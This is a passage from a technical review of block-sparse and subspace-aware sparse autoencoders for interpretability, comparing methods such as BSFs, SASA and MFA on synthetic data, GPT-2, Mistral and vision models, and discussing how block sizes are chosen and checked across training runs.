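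$$z_j=\begin{cases}u_j & \text{if } \|u_j\|_2 \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The three versions differ in how they compute and select the coefficients:

- The Vanilla BSF uses $u_j=E_jx+c_j$, where the encoder matrix $E_j$ and the offset $c_j$ are learned separately from the atoms, and keeps the $k$ largest blocks.
- The Grassmannian BSF uses $u_j=\gamma D_j^\top x$ and also keeps the $k$ largest blocks. The atoms of each block are orthonormal, and $\gamma$ is a single learned number for the whole model.
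- The Group Lasso BSF computes $u_j$ like the Vanilla BSF but sets $z_j=\max(0,\ 1-\theta_j/\|u_j\|_2)\,u_j$, with a learned threshold $\theta_j$ for each block. Its training loss adds a penalty on the sum of the block norms.

The model selects blocks only by their norms, so the basis inside a block doesn't matter. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which applies BSFs to models that control robots, explains why a block must switch on or off as a whole. If the model could select coefficients separately, the norm would no longer measure the presence of one feature, and the block would break up into single atoms.

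The coefficients can also be negative, unlike in many SAEs. Two perpendicular atoms with nonnegative coefficients cover only a quarter of their plane, so they cannot represent a circle around the origin.

Selecting all blocks in a single pass is fast but less accurate than BOMP, which recomputes the residual after each choice. For the point (3, 6, 4, 8) from the six-atom example, BOMP stops after selecting block 3. With $k=2$, a Grassmannian BSF must also select block 2. If $\gamma=1$, this adds (0, 0, 4, 8) to a reconstruction that was already exact, giving (3, 6, 8, 16). Even the best $\gamma$ for this point, 0.56, leaves 8% of the point's energy unexplained. The Vanilla BSF's separate encoder can learn to reduce this double counting, but it applies the same linear map whichever blocks are active.

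Blocks that are never selected would otherwise receive no training signal, so an additional loss term trains the $k$ blocks that narrowly missed selection to reconstruct the remaining error.

Fel and colleagues justify counting blocks with a probability model. Each block is active with probability $q$, its coefficients are then uniform in a ball of radius $R$, and the data contain Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable code minimises

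$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of active blocks}),\qquad \lambda=\sigma^2\log\!\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\,\mathrm{vol}(R)\right)$$

where $\mathrm{vol}(R)$ is the volume of the ball. This motivates the form of the penalty but cannot set its size, because a volume depends on the unit of length. For a plane with $q=0.1$, the logarithm is 3.3 if $R=1$. In a unit ten times as long, the same ball has $R=0.1$ and the logarithm is −1.3, which would reward extra blocks.

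### A test with known shapes

Fel and colleagues tested the three versions on synthetic data with 128 factors in 128 dimensions. Half of the factors were line segments, and the other half were curved or flat shapes such as circles, disks, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of points from four factors, without noise. The factors' subspaces have about 237 dimensions in total, so they have to overlap. This makes the test harder in one respect than the benchmark by Bhalla and colleagues, where the space has enough dimensions to hold all the subspaces without overlap.

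The score matches each factor to the block whose activity best predicts the factor's presence. It then measures how much of the variance of the factor's contribution this block alone reconstructs, on the data points where the factor is active:

| Method | Variance explained per factor |
|---|---|
| Oracle with the true active subspaces | 0.99 |
| The three BSFs | 0.93–0.97 |
| SAE | about 0.53 |

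Each method ran with its best settings from a sweep. The best Vanilla BSF had blocks of four atoms and twice as many blocks as there were factors. Spare blocks probably help training because when two factors start in the same block, one can move to a spare block. In the simulations by Rosenblum and colleagues, BK-SVD had no spare blocks.

The SAE is scored using only as many atoms as the factor has dimensions, such as two for a circle. Goodfire, which published the work, describes choosing the best atoms as an advantage for the SAE, but the limit on their number is also a restriction. In the example of eight atoms on a circle, the atoms together reconstruct the circle well, but any two of them cover only a quarter of the points and would score about 0.24. The low score therefore shows that the SAE has spread the factors over many atoms, not that it has lost the information.

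The score is much less sensitive to the opposite error, a block that holds several factors. If one block holds two unrelated segments, the second is active on only 3/127 (2.4%) of the data points where the first is active, so the block would still score about 0.98. A block of four atoms that holds four segments would score 0.93. The plots show six factors that the BSFs recovered intact, but the averages alone do not establish that most blocks hold one factor each. Counting how often each block is active without its matched factor would test this.

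### Repairing two related models

Two other recent models use units with several dimensions. Francel's SMixAE passes the data through small networks called experts, each producing a few coefficients, and selects experts by the norm of these coefficients. It scored 0.71 on the same test. Fel and colleagues made two changes. They allowed negative values throughout, and they selected the largest blocks for each data point rather than across a whole batch. The score rose to 0.85.

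*From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which divides the activations of a language model into regions. Each region has a centre $\mu_c$ and a few directions of variation, the columns of $W_c$. The model assumes that every data point comes from a single region $c$:

$$x=\mu_c+W_c\,z+\varepsilon$$

Apart from the centres and the noise $\varepsilon$, this is the case $k=1$, where sorting the data by subspace is enough. The test data are sums of four factors, and MFA scored only 0.38 on them.

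When a point could belong to several regions, MFA takes a weighted average of their reconstructions. Such an average can equal a sum of points from different subspaces, although Fel and colleagues argue that it can't. For example, the average of (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 4) is (2, 1, 1, 2), which is also the sum of (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2). But MFA computes each reconstruction as if its region were the only source, so it doesn't double them to make up for the averaging. With two perpendicular planes and equal weights, it reconstructs (2, 1, 1, 2) as (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1), which is half the correct length.

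Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces that MFA learned. For each data point, they selected several of these subspaces and fitted their contributions jointly by least squares. This raised the score to 0.88, which suggests that MFA had found useful subspaces and failed mainly in combining them. They call this decoding a heuristic because it contradicts MFA's assumption of one region per point.

### One block for curves

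InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains neurons that detect curves. Each responds to a narrow range of orientations, and together they cover the full circle. The atoms of an SAE trained on these activations fill some of the gaps between the neurons but divide the circle in the same way. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with blocks of 16 atoms and found one block that is active for curves of every orientation.

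To see how the block represents orientation, researchers showed the network artificial curves rotated through 360 degrees and split the block's response into harmonics. The first harmonic goes around a circle once per full turn of the curve and accounts for 59% of the variance. The second goes around twice and accounts for 18%, and the third goes around three times and accounts for 12%.

Any closed path can be written as a sum of harmonics, so noise could produce the higher ones. To test this, Fel and colleagues kept the first harmonic of the block's input and replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy. The second and third harmonics fell to 0.04% each, which rules out noise as their source.

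They also suggest that neurons which respond equally to a curve and its 180-degree rotation read the second harmonic. The test doesn't show this, because ordinary curve detectors would produce higher harmonics anyway. Identical detectors spaced evenly around the circle, with bell-shaped responses of standard deviation 24 degrees, would give a second harmonic 59% as strong as the first and a third 25% as strong. In the network's raw response, the figures are 59% and 39%.

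The harmonics belong to one feature, whatever their origin. The first harmonic determines the orientation, and the orientation determines the other two harmonics, so the three planes are not independent. The feature has one degree of freedom but occupies about six dimensions, so a BSF with blocks of two atoms would have to split it across blocks.

In the vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues looked for blocks that track the lighting of a scene. They rendered twelve 3D models under a moving sun and ranked all blocks by how closely they tracked the light. One block tracked the object's brightness and another the amount of shadow, whatever the object was. However, the first block matches the true brightness through its norm, a single number that one SAE atom could also supply. A match between known properties of the scene and the position inside the block would be stronger evidence for a multidimensional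 feature.

Fel and colleagues expect that block sparsity would not suit language or video if applied directly, because the structure of these data may be hierarchical or depend on time. Dalili and Mahdavi applied a similar model to language.

### Why an ℓ1 penalty favours extra atoms

Dalili and Mahdavi show that an ℓ1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, favours extra atoms in a plane. The preference follows from the residual that the penalty leaves. The objective is half the squared error plus this penalty.

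With two perpendicular atoms and $\lambda=0.1$, coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6 would reconstruct the point (0.8, 0.6) exactly, but the penalty shrinks each by 0.1. The best code is therefore (0.7, 0.5), with a residual of (0.1, 0.1) and an objective of 0.130.

We now add the atom (1, 1)/√2, which lies in the same plane. Its inner product with the residual is 0.141. A small coefficient on this atom reduces the error at a rate of 0.141 and raises the penalty at a rate of only 0.1, so using the atom lowers the objective. The best code now gives the first atom 0.14 and the new one 0.79, and the objective falls to 0.099. Both codes use two atoms, but the new pair lies closer to the point and needs smaller coefficients overall.

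In general, let the new atom have length 1 and coordinates $c_1,\dots,c_d$ in the basis of old atoms. For points whose coordinates have the same signs and are all larger than $\lambda$, its inner product with the residual is

$$\lambda\,(|c_1|+\dots+|c_d|)$$

This exceeds $\lambda$ unless the new atom equals an old one or its negative, so a new atom lowers the objective for these points.

The result assumes the best possible code for each point and applies only to the ℓ1 penalty. It does not explain splitting in SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients, including the main baselines in Dalili and Mahdavi's experiments.

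### Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), resembles the Vanilla BSF. It also fixes equal-sized blocks in advance, which they call groups, and keeps those with the largest norms. Its loss adds a penalty on each block's reconstruction map $D_jE_j$:

$$\text{average of }\|x-\hat x\|_2^2\;+\;\lambda\sum_j\|D_jE_j\|_*$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values, so a block pays for each dimension it uses.

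Because of this penalty, a feature spread evenly over a sphere ends up in a single block, as their recovery theorem shows. For example, on a circle of radius 1 with $\lambda=0.1$ and one active block per data point, one block covering the whole circle achieves a loss of 0.19. If two blocks split the circle, with one taking the points closer to the horizontal axis and the other taking the rest, each would still need both dimensions of the plane. The penalty would then apply twice, and the loss would be at least 0.33.

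The SASA objective therefore discourages splitting a feature, but it does not discourage merging several into one block. Suppose two features lie in perpendicular planes and never occur together. Putting both in one block of four atoms gives the same total penalty as using two separate blocks, because the penalty counts dimensions and both arrangements use four. If the features sometimes occur together, sharing a block is an advantage, since it takes up only one of the $k$ places.

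The theorem also doesn't extend to data points with several active features. Each feature then affects the norms of other blocks, so the encoder may select the wrong blocks. In the six-atom example, the point (5, 0, 5, 0) is the sum of (5, 0, 0, 0) from block 1 and (0, 0, 5, 0) from block 2. With a Grassmannian encoder and $\gamma=1$, blocks 1 and 2 each have norm 5, but block 3, which contributed nothing, has norm 7.

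For a known dictionary with orthonormal blocks, a classical result guarantees that BOMP selects the correct blocks if the cosine between any two directions from different blocks is below $1/(2k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of active blocks. With ten active blocks, this limit is about 0.053. Dalili and Mahdavi measured the overlap between the 500 most active groups of a GPT-2 SASA with ten active groups. They found the largest cosine between directions in each pair of groups, and the median over pairs was 0.131. The guarantee therefore would not apply to this SASA even if the dictionary were known and the encoder used BOMP, but selection may still work because the condition is sufficient, not necessary.

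### Results on GPT-2 and Mistral

For the main comparison, Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA and three kinds of SAE on the same 300 million tokens of GPT-2 activations. Every model had 24,576 atoms and about 120 nonzero coefficients per token. SASA had 4,096 groups of six atoms and activated 20 groups for each token.

| Model | Prediction score | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Explanation score |
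|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

The prediction score measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. It is 100% for the original activations and 0% when they are set to zero. SASA loses 1.3 points, three to four times as much as the SAEs do.

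The absorption scores measure how much of a feature's role other units take over, so lower is better. The first-letter test uses features such as "starts with S" and scores single coefficients, so its results depend on the basis inside each SASA group. The family test uses ten categories, such as weekdays, countries and colours, and treats each group as one unit, so the basis doesn't affect its results. SASA's advantage on the first-letter test also varies with the settings. With 60 nonzero coefficients instead of 120, SASA did worse than the BatchTopK SAE, at 10.7% against 9.1%.

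For the explanation score, a language model describes a unit from examples and then uses the description to predict where else the unit is active. SASA scored three to five points lower than the SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description may not fit a group that combines several related values. A group that combines separate features would cause the same problem.

They also tested whether the units that detect a category encode which member is present, for example which weekday. A linear classifier using one SASA group identified the member in 86.2% of cases, compared with 68.9% using up to six atoms of the best SAE. But the test included only units that are active on at least half of the category's examples. An atom that responds only to Monday would usually be excluded, although six single-day atoms could together identify all seven days. The comparison therefore shows that SASA's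 general weekday detector also encodes the day, but not that the SAE lacks this information.

On Mistral 7B, SASA had lower first-letter absorption than a published SAE (25.9% against 66.1%) and a slightly better prediction score (95.1% against 94.1%). But the SAE also has twice as many atoms, was trained on twice as many tokens and uses 285 nonzero coefficients per token, compared with 80 for SASA. The matched GPT-2 runs are therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of grouping.

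SASA reduces splitting but doesn't eliminate it. In Mistral, eight groups respond to the names of months. The two most active account for 67% of the total activity, while the SAE's top twelve atoms account for 28%. In the largest SASA group, the average codes of the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order.

A feature with more dimensions than a group has atoms has to be split across groups. A test with known subspaces confirmed this. With groups of eight atoms, features of up to eight dimensions needed one group on average, and features of 12 or 16 dimensions needed about two.

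### Steering with a group

To test whether the groups affect Mistral's output, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the group that best detects months and the one that best detects weekdays. They used prompts that repeat a sentence but stop before the month or weekday, such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". At "Monday", they removed the part of the activation that lies in the group's subspace.

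In a second experiment, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added the group's average contribution for months or weekdays, multiplied by two. The table gives the total probability of month names in the month prompts and of weekday names in the weekday prompts:

| Intervention | Months | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Name present, no change | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Remove the matching group's subspace | 40.9% | 45.2% |
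| Remove the other concept's subspace | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Remove a random subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Name replaced, no change | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Add the matching group's vector | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| Add the other concept's vector | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| Add a random vector | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The controls used vectors of the same length, so the effect depends on the direction of the change, not its size. About half of the original probability remains after removal. Other groups may carry part of the information, or earlier layers may already have copied it to other positions in the text.

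This is good evidence that the model uses what the groups represent, but not that it needs more than one dimension. The added vector is an average over all months or all weekdays, so it is a single direction that promotes the whole category. A more specific test would be to move the code from March to August within the group and check whether the model then predicts August.

### Is the calendar group one feature?

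Group 1473 of the GPT-2 SASA responds to days, months, years and seasons. Dalili and Mahdavi collected its six coefficients on natural text and projected them with PCA. The four categories occupy different regions of the plot.

One plot also shows the months arranged in a circle, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plot uses a linear map fitted to bring the average codes of the twelve months as close as possible to evenly spaced points on a circle. With six coefficients to combine, such a fit would explain about 55% of the variance on average even if the codes were random. The plotted seasons are averages of the corresponding months, so their positions add no evidence.

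Whether the group counts as one feature depends on the definition. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, it is a mixture of several features if the weekday codes vary in some directions and the month codes in others. Separate regions in a plot suggest this but don't prove it, because two regions can lie far apart and still vary in the same directions. Under Theis's criterion, the group could be a single irreducible block, because the weekday and month parts are dependent if a token is always one or the other but never both.

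If removing the weekday directions from the GPT-2 group lowers only weekday predictions, and removing the month directions lowers only month predictions, it makes sense to treat them as two features. In Mistral, days and months have separate groups, and removing one hardly affects the other. So it is plausible that the GPT-2 group also combines features that could be separated, and the SASA objective doesn't reward separating them. Seasons and months may be harder to separate, because a month largely determines the season.

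The same question applies to other groups. One GPT-2 group contains names of sports, championships and awards in three separate clusters. In image models, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) shows that some groups respond to one kind of object and others have mixed responses. Its training uses labelled image regions to guide what each group holds, so the groups' contents come partly from people rather than only from the activations.

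### A group-sparse autoencoder without blocks of atoms

"Group-sparse" doesn't always refer to groups of atoms. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) studies models such as CLIP, which represent images and text in a common space. Ordinary SAEs trained on such a space tend to learn some atoms that are active only for images and others that are active only for text.

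Their remedy is to train on pairs, such as a photograph and its caption. If the image has the code $z$ and the caption the code $w$, the loss includes the penalty

$$\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

Each group consists of one atom's two coefficients, one for the image and one for its caption. If the image and caption each use one atom with coefficient 1, the penalty is 2 when the atoms differ and 1.41 when they are the same. Training also masks the same random set of atoms for both, so both can be encoded only with atoms from the remaining set.

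The method therefore learns which atoms images and text share, not which atoms span a common subspace. Every atom is still its own block, with $s=1$. The method works well for its own purpose. When Kaushik and colleagues classified CIFAR-10 images by comparing their codes with those of the class names, accuracy rose from 65.7% with an ordinary SAE to 84.2% with their method, while CLIP itself reached 91.6%.

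## How is the size of a block chosen?

Reconstruction error alone cannot determine the best block size, because the size with the lowest error depends on what else is held fixed. If the number of active blocks is fixed, larger blocks can only lower the best possible error. Fel and colleagues trained 96 configurations of each of their three BSFs on the vision model DINOv3, and the explained variance on held-out activations rose with the block size, the number of blocks and the number of active blocks. Measuring the error by its effect on the model's output does not settle the block size either. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports how much the likelihood of recorded robot actions changes when reconstructions replace the model's activations, and this change was also smaller with larger blocks.

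If the number of nonzero coefficients is fixed instead, the preference reverses. Cutting each group of eight atoms into four pairs turns a code with 15 active groups of eight into a code with 60 active pairs. Smaller groups therefore allow every code that larger ones allow, and more. Dalili and Mahdavi varied the group size of SASA in this way on GPT-2, with 12,288 atoms and 120 nonzero coefficients per token:

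| Atoms per group | Active groups | Prediction score | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Member prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 99.0% | 12.3% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 30 | 98.8% | 14.7% | 36.0% | 95.7% |
| 6 | 20 | 98.5% | 15.1% | 25.5% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 15 | 98.4% | 13.2% | 5.1% | 91.4% |

The best block size depends on the benchmark and the number of coefficients. With 120 coefficients, the prediction score, which measures reconstruction, is best for pairs. Family absorption is lowest, which is best, for groups of eight, and member prediction (here from up to 24 atoms) is best for groups of four or six. With 240 coefficients, family absorption is lowest for groups of six.

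### A range of sizes for SAC

The user sets the maximum block size in SAC. Rosenblum and colleagues consider a user who knows only that the block sizes lie between $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$.

In Rosenblum and colleagues' method, the maximum block size limits the merging and also sets how many atoms OMP may select for each data point before any blocks are formed. If the limit on merging is too low, SAC cannot recover the larger blocks. If OMP may select too many atoms, it adds some that did not contribute to the data point, and SAC counts false overlaps. They therefore recommend using separate values, with OMP selecting $k\times s_{\text{low}}$ atoms and SAC then merging blocks up to size $s_{\text{high}}$.

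Coding with too few atoms also loses true overlaps, but it doesn't necessarily change their ranking. Suppose $k=2$ and $s_{\text{low}}=2$, so OMP selects four atoms, while a data point made from two blocks of three uses six. If OMP is equally likely to find any four of the six, any two of the six appear together in 40% of the codes for such points, whether or not they share a block, so all overlaps from these points shrink by the same factor.

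Rosenblum and colleagues tested the advice on two dictionaries of 60 atoms:

- The first had 12 blocks of two and 12 blocks of three. Coding with the smaller size gave better results than coding with the larger one.
- The second had 30 blocks of two, but the limit on merging was wrongly set to three. With $s_{\text{low}}=2$, the method still recovered a considerable part of the blocks.

In both experiments, the method recovered a smaller share of the blocks than in the earlier simulations, which the researchers attribute to the small block sizes. Its reconstruction error was also not much lower than that of K-SVD, which could use $k\times s_{\text{high}}$ coefficients.

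The second experiment is easier than it sounds, because once SAC has found the 30 correct pairs, it cannot merge any two of them without exceeding the limit of three atoms. With a limit of four, it would go on to merge the pairs into 15 blocks of four. Each block would be at a distance of 0.71 from the planes it contains, so none would count as recovered. The experiment shows that SAC can tolerate a limit that is one atom too high for blocks of two, but not that it tolerates limits that are too high in general.

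A rule that stops merging when the overlap is no larger than chance would help. With 5,000 data points, two active blocks per point and correct codes, atoms of the same pair share about 333 points, while atoms of different pairs share about 11 by chance. Eksioglu's rule stops only when the overlap is zero, so it would not prevent the wrong merges here.

SAC can return blocks of different sizes without requiring the user to set a penalty weight. But where the data do not favour any merge, as with the four perpendicular atoms that can be paired in three ways, the size limit alone determines the block size.

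### Offering an autoencoder several sizes

In synthetic data where half the features were line segments, Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks of three that had each absorbed up to three linear features. They therefore tried training with mixed block sizes, using 128 single atoms, 38 blocks of two and 90 blocks of three, but their four selection rules failed in different ways.

The first rule kept the blocks with the largest norms. Larger blocks have larger norms on average, so most segments ended up in blocks of three, and the model failed to recover the curved features. The second rule divided each norm by the square root of the block size, which makes the averages comparable. With this rule, the model selected single atoms too often.

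A likely reason is that selection depends on unusually large norms rather than average ones. If all coefficients are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the norm exceeds 2 in 5% of cases for a single atom and in 26% for a block of three. The division leaves the first figure at 5% but lowers the second to 0.7%. The correction therefore replaces a bias towards large blocks with one towards small blocks.

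The third rule subtracted an adjustable amount per atom from each block's norm. The fourth replaced the fixed number of active blocks with thresholds and a penalty on how many blocks are active. A better-calibrated rule might remove the bias, but features would probably still stay in the blocks where they first settled.

### Shrinking unused dimensions

SASA instead starts with groups that may be too large and shrinks their unneeded dimensions with a nuclear-norm penalty, $\lambda\|D_jE_j\|_*$ for each group $j$. This norm is the sum of the singular values, and it equals the smallest value of $\tfrac12(\|D_j\|_F^2+\|E_j\|_F^2)$ over all atoms and encoders with the same product. The penalty is therefore closely related to weight decay, which penalises large weights.

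Its effect on one direction inside a group is easy to calculate if other groups do not interfere. Let $m$ be the average squared coefficient of the feature along that direction, counting the data points where the feature is absent as zero. If the group reproduces the coefficient multiplied by $\sigma$, the direction contributes $m(1-\sigma)^2+\lambda\sigma$ to the loss. The best value is

$$\sigma=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\lambda}{2m}\right)$$

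The group drops every direction with $m$ below $\lambda/2$ and shrinks the others. The weight $\lambda$ therefore sets the cut-off, much like the threshold $\theta$ in Theis's block diagonalisation.

The estimated size depends on how often a feature occurs, because $m$ does. For $\lambda=0.1$ and a circle of radius 1, the group keeps both directions with $\sigma=0.9$ if the circle is always active. If it is active on 20% of the data points, $\sigma$ falls to 0.5, and at 10% or less the circle disappears. A rare plane with one strong and one weak direction could lose only the weak one and look like a line. The cut-off also depends on the scale of the data, since doubling all activations quadruples $m$.

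Dalili and Mahdavi's recovery theorem has a similar restriction. For a feature spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions, it requires the weight $\lambda$ to be less than $t^2/d$. At the same radius, the upper limit for an eight-dimensional feature is a quarter of that for a two-dimensional one. To choose a weight that is safe for all features, the user would need to know something about their sizes in advance.

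They tested the penalty on synthetic activations, each the sum of eight out of 128 features with one to eight dimensions. The model had 128 groups of ten atoms and activated eight groups per data point. They defined a group's effective rank as the smallest number of singular values of $D_jE_j$ whose squares add up to at least 90% of the total:

| Penalty weight | Groups matched to 1-dimensional features | Groups matched to 8-dimensional features | Explained variance |
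|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 98.3% |
| 300 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 97.2% |

Ten equal singular values would give an effective rank of 9, so without the penalty the groups were nearly full whatever the size of their feature. The penalty separated small features from large ones but made reconstruction modestly worse. An average of 4.2 is still far from the correct answer of 1, so in this test the group sizes found with the penalty were more useful for ranking features by size than for estimating the size of each one.

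The averages also include only active groups that captured at least half of their feature's subspace, so they leave out the worst failures. The weight of 300 is little help in choosing a weight for other data, since the same researchers used 0.5 in their GPT-2 comparison.

### Counting bits

The minimum description length principle selects the model that allows the shortest complete description of the data, including the model's parameters. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) applied it to choose how sparse the codes and how large the dictionary should be. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applied it to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In one example, sending all 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 activation takes 5,376 bits per token, while an SAE code takes 1,405. If the dictionary had one atom for every possible activation, each code would need only one active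 atom, but the dictionary would be enormous, so the sparsest code does not give the shortest overall description.

Fel and colleagues extended the calculation to blocks. Suppose there are $G$ blocks of $s$ atoms, $k$ of them active, and $L$ data points in $N$ dimensions. The number of bits per data point is

$$\underbrace{\log_2\binom{G}{k}}_{\text{support}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j}q_j\sum_{i=1}^{s}\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{v_{ji}}{\delta}\Big)}_{\text{code}}+\underbrace{\sum_{a=1}^{N}\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\rho_a}{\delta}\Big)}_{\text{residual}}+\underbrace{\frac{G\,s\,(N-s)}{2L}\log_2 L}_{\text{dictionary}}$$

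- The support term is the cost of stating which blocks are active.
- The code term is the cost of the coefficients. Block $j$ is active on a share $q_j$ of the data points, and its coefficients then have variances $v_{ji}$ along their principal axes.
- The residual term is the cost of what the blocks leave unexplained, with variances $\rho_a$.
- The dictionary term spreads the cost of the subspaces over all data points. A subspace takes $s(N-s)$ numbers to specify rather than $sN$, because the basis inside a block is arbitrary.

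The tolerance $\delta$ is the error that the description may leave in each direction.

Choosing ten active blocks out of 1,000 blocks of three takes about 78 bits. Choosing 30 atoms separately in an SAE with the same 3,000 atoms takes about 239 bits. Blocks save these bits only if the SAE needs all 30 atoms. If ten single atoms were enough, choosing them would take 94 bits, but the SAE would have 20 fewer coefficients to send than the block dictionary.

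For fixed $G$ and $k$, the support term does not depend on the block size $s$, so the other three terms determine the best size. Larger blocks reduce the residual term and increase the code and dictionary terms. With a tolerance of 20% of a reference variance, the Grassmannian BSF described DINOv3 activations in the fewest bits with blocks of two to four dimensions. The best size decreased as the number of blocks grew. The Vanilla BSF did best with blocks of one to three dimensions, so single atoms were sometimes the best choice. The Group Lasso BSF tolerated the largest blocks.

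Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and that they tried only a few sizes. They consider the general advantage of moderate blocks reliable, but they don't put the same trust in any particular block size.

The comparison with SAEs is less direct than the support example suggests because each curve keeps $G$ and $k$ fixed. The SAE at $s=1$ therefore has fewer atoms and fewer nonzero coefficients than the block models on the same curve. A closer comparison would be between 8,192 blocks of four with eight active and 32,768 single atoms with 32 active. The support term is then about 89 bits for the blocks and 362 bits for the single atoms, but the total also depends on how well each model reconstructs the data.

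The calculation can also give larger blocks for the same features when there is more data, because enlarging the blocks then adds fewer bits per data point to the dictionary term. For 32,768 blocks in DINOv3's 768 dimensions, going from three atoms per block to four adds about 29 bits per data point with 10 million data points, but only 0.4 bits with a billion.

Fel and colleagues set the tolerance by degrading the activations until performance on downstream tasks began to drop. Classification and segmentation were essentially unaffected as long as the activations kept about 80% of their variance, but depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to retain 95% of its accuracy. Blocks kept their advantage at tolerances of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%.

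For a single feature, however, the tolerance can determine which block size is chosen. Consider seven equally likely weekdays, evenly spaced on a circle of fixed size. Coding them with one block of two atoms takes 2.6 bits for the coefficients if $\delta$ is 20% of each coordinate's variance, and 6.7 bits if it is 1%. Coding them with seven single atoms, used one at a time, takes no bits for the coefficients, because each atom's coefficient is constant, and 2.8 bits to choose among the atoms at either tolerance. Leaving aside the dictionary term, the two-atom block takes slightly fewer bits at 20%, and the seven single atoms take far fewer at 1%. The code term treats the coefficients as Gaussian, so it doesn't account for the fact that only seven positions occur.

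Fel and colleagues used description length to choose one block size for the whole dictionary. One could also calculate it for blocks of different sizes, but the model would first have to learn such blocks, and Jerpelea and Ananthram's training failed at that step.

### What an average near three means

To see how much of each block is in use, Fel and colleagues calculated its stable rank. For a block whose coefficients have variances $v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots\ge v_s$ along their principal axes, this is

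$$\frac{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_s}{v_1}$$

The stable rank of a block's codes is 1 if the codes lie on a line and $s$, the block size, if they vary equally in all directions. In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near three, even for blocks of 16 atoms. Fel and colleagues conclude that features in this model are roughly three-dimensional on average.

The stable rank needs no tolerance or penalty weight, but it can be small even when much of a block's variance lies in many weaker directions. For example, a block of 16 atoms has a stable rank of 3 if it has three directions of variance 1 and no variance elsewhere. So does a block of 16 atoms with one direction of variance 1 and fifteen of variance 2/15. Keeping three directions would preserve all of the first block's variance but only 42% of the second's.

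The real blocks also seem to have many weaker directions. Fel and colleagues calculated an entropy-based effective rank as well, which gives more weight to small variances. By this measure, blocks of 16 atoms in the Vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs used about ten dimensions, compared with about three by the other measure. Blocks of the same size in the Group Lasso BSF used about three by the entropy-based measure.

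How the stable rank was calculated is also somewhat unclear. The appendix describes it as a statistic of the covariance matrix. Taken literally, this means squaring every variance in the formula, which gives 1.3 instead of 3 for the second block.

Nor is three a general constant. In the robot model MolmoAct2, the average stable rank was about 5.3 for blocks of 16 atoms.

Even an accurate average gives little information about any one feature. If half the features had one dimension and half had five, the average would be three, although no feature had three. Stable rank can also be misleading for a single feature, such as the curve block in InceptionV1. If each harmonic varies equally along both axes of its plane, the block's stable rank is about 3.4, but the feature has one degree of freedom and occupies about six dimensions.

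A block may also hold several features. Three unrelated line segments in perpendicular directions, equally strong and equally frequent, give a stable rank of 3, just like one feature that varies evenly in three dimensions. The two cases differ in how the coefficients vary together. If the segments are rarely active at the same time, most codes lie along three separate lines, while the codes of a single three-dimensional feature can point in any direction.

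## Do repeated runs find the same blocks?

Nobody knows the true blocks of real activations, so the remaining check is to train again with a different random seed and compare the results. If the data determine the blocks and training reaches the optimum, both runs must find the same subspaces. If the subspaces differ, at least one of these conditions fails.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because all of them may be wrong in the same way. For the seven weekdays, a method with single atoms would find seven lines in every run, while a method with one block of two atoms would find their common plane in every run. Changing only the seed tests the search and whether the optimum is unique under one set of assumptions. Changing the number of atoms, the block size or the training data also tests whether the result depends on those choices.

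### Measuring agreement between two runs

Let $S$ and $S'$, with $s$ and $s'$ columns, be orthonormal bases for the subspaces spanned by one block from each run. The singular values of $S^\top S'$ are the cosines of the principal angles between these subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Two planes that share a line and are otherwise perpendicular have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees.

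The squared cosines add up to $\|S^\top S'\|_F^2$, which gives a single score:

$$O=\frac{2\,\|S^\top S'\|_F^2}{s+s'}$$

*A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) uses this overlap to compare ten seeds in models of brain activity. For blocks of equal size, $O$ is 1 minus the square of the distance that Rosenblum and colleagues used, so identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. A difference in size lowers the score even when one block contains the other. For example, a line inside a plane scores 2/3.

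The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then pairs the blocks one to one to maximize their total overlap.

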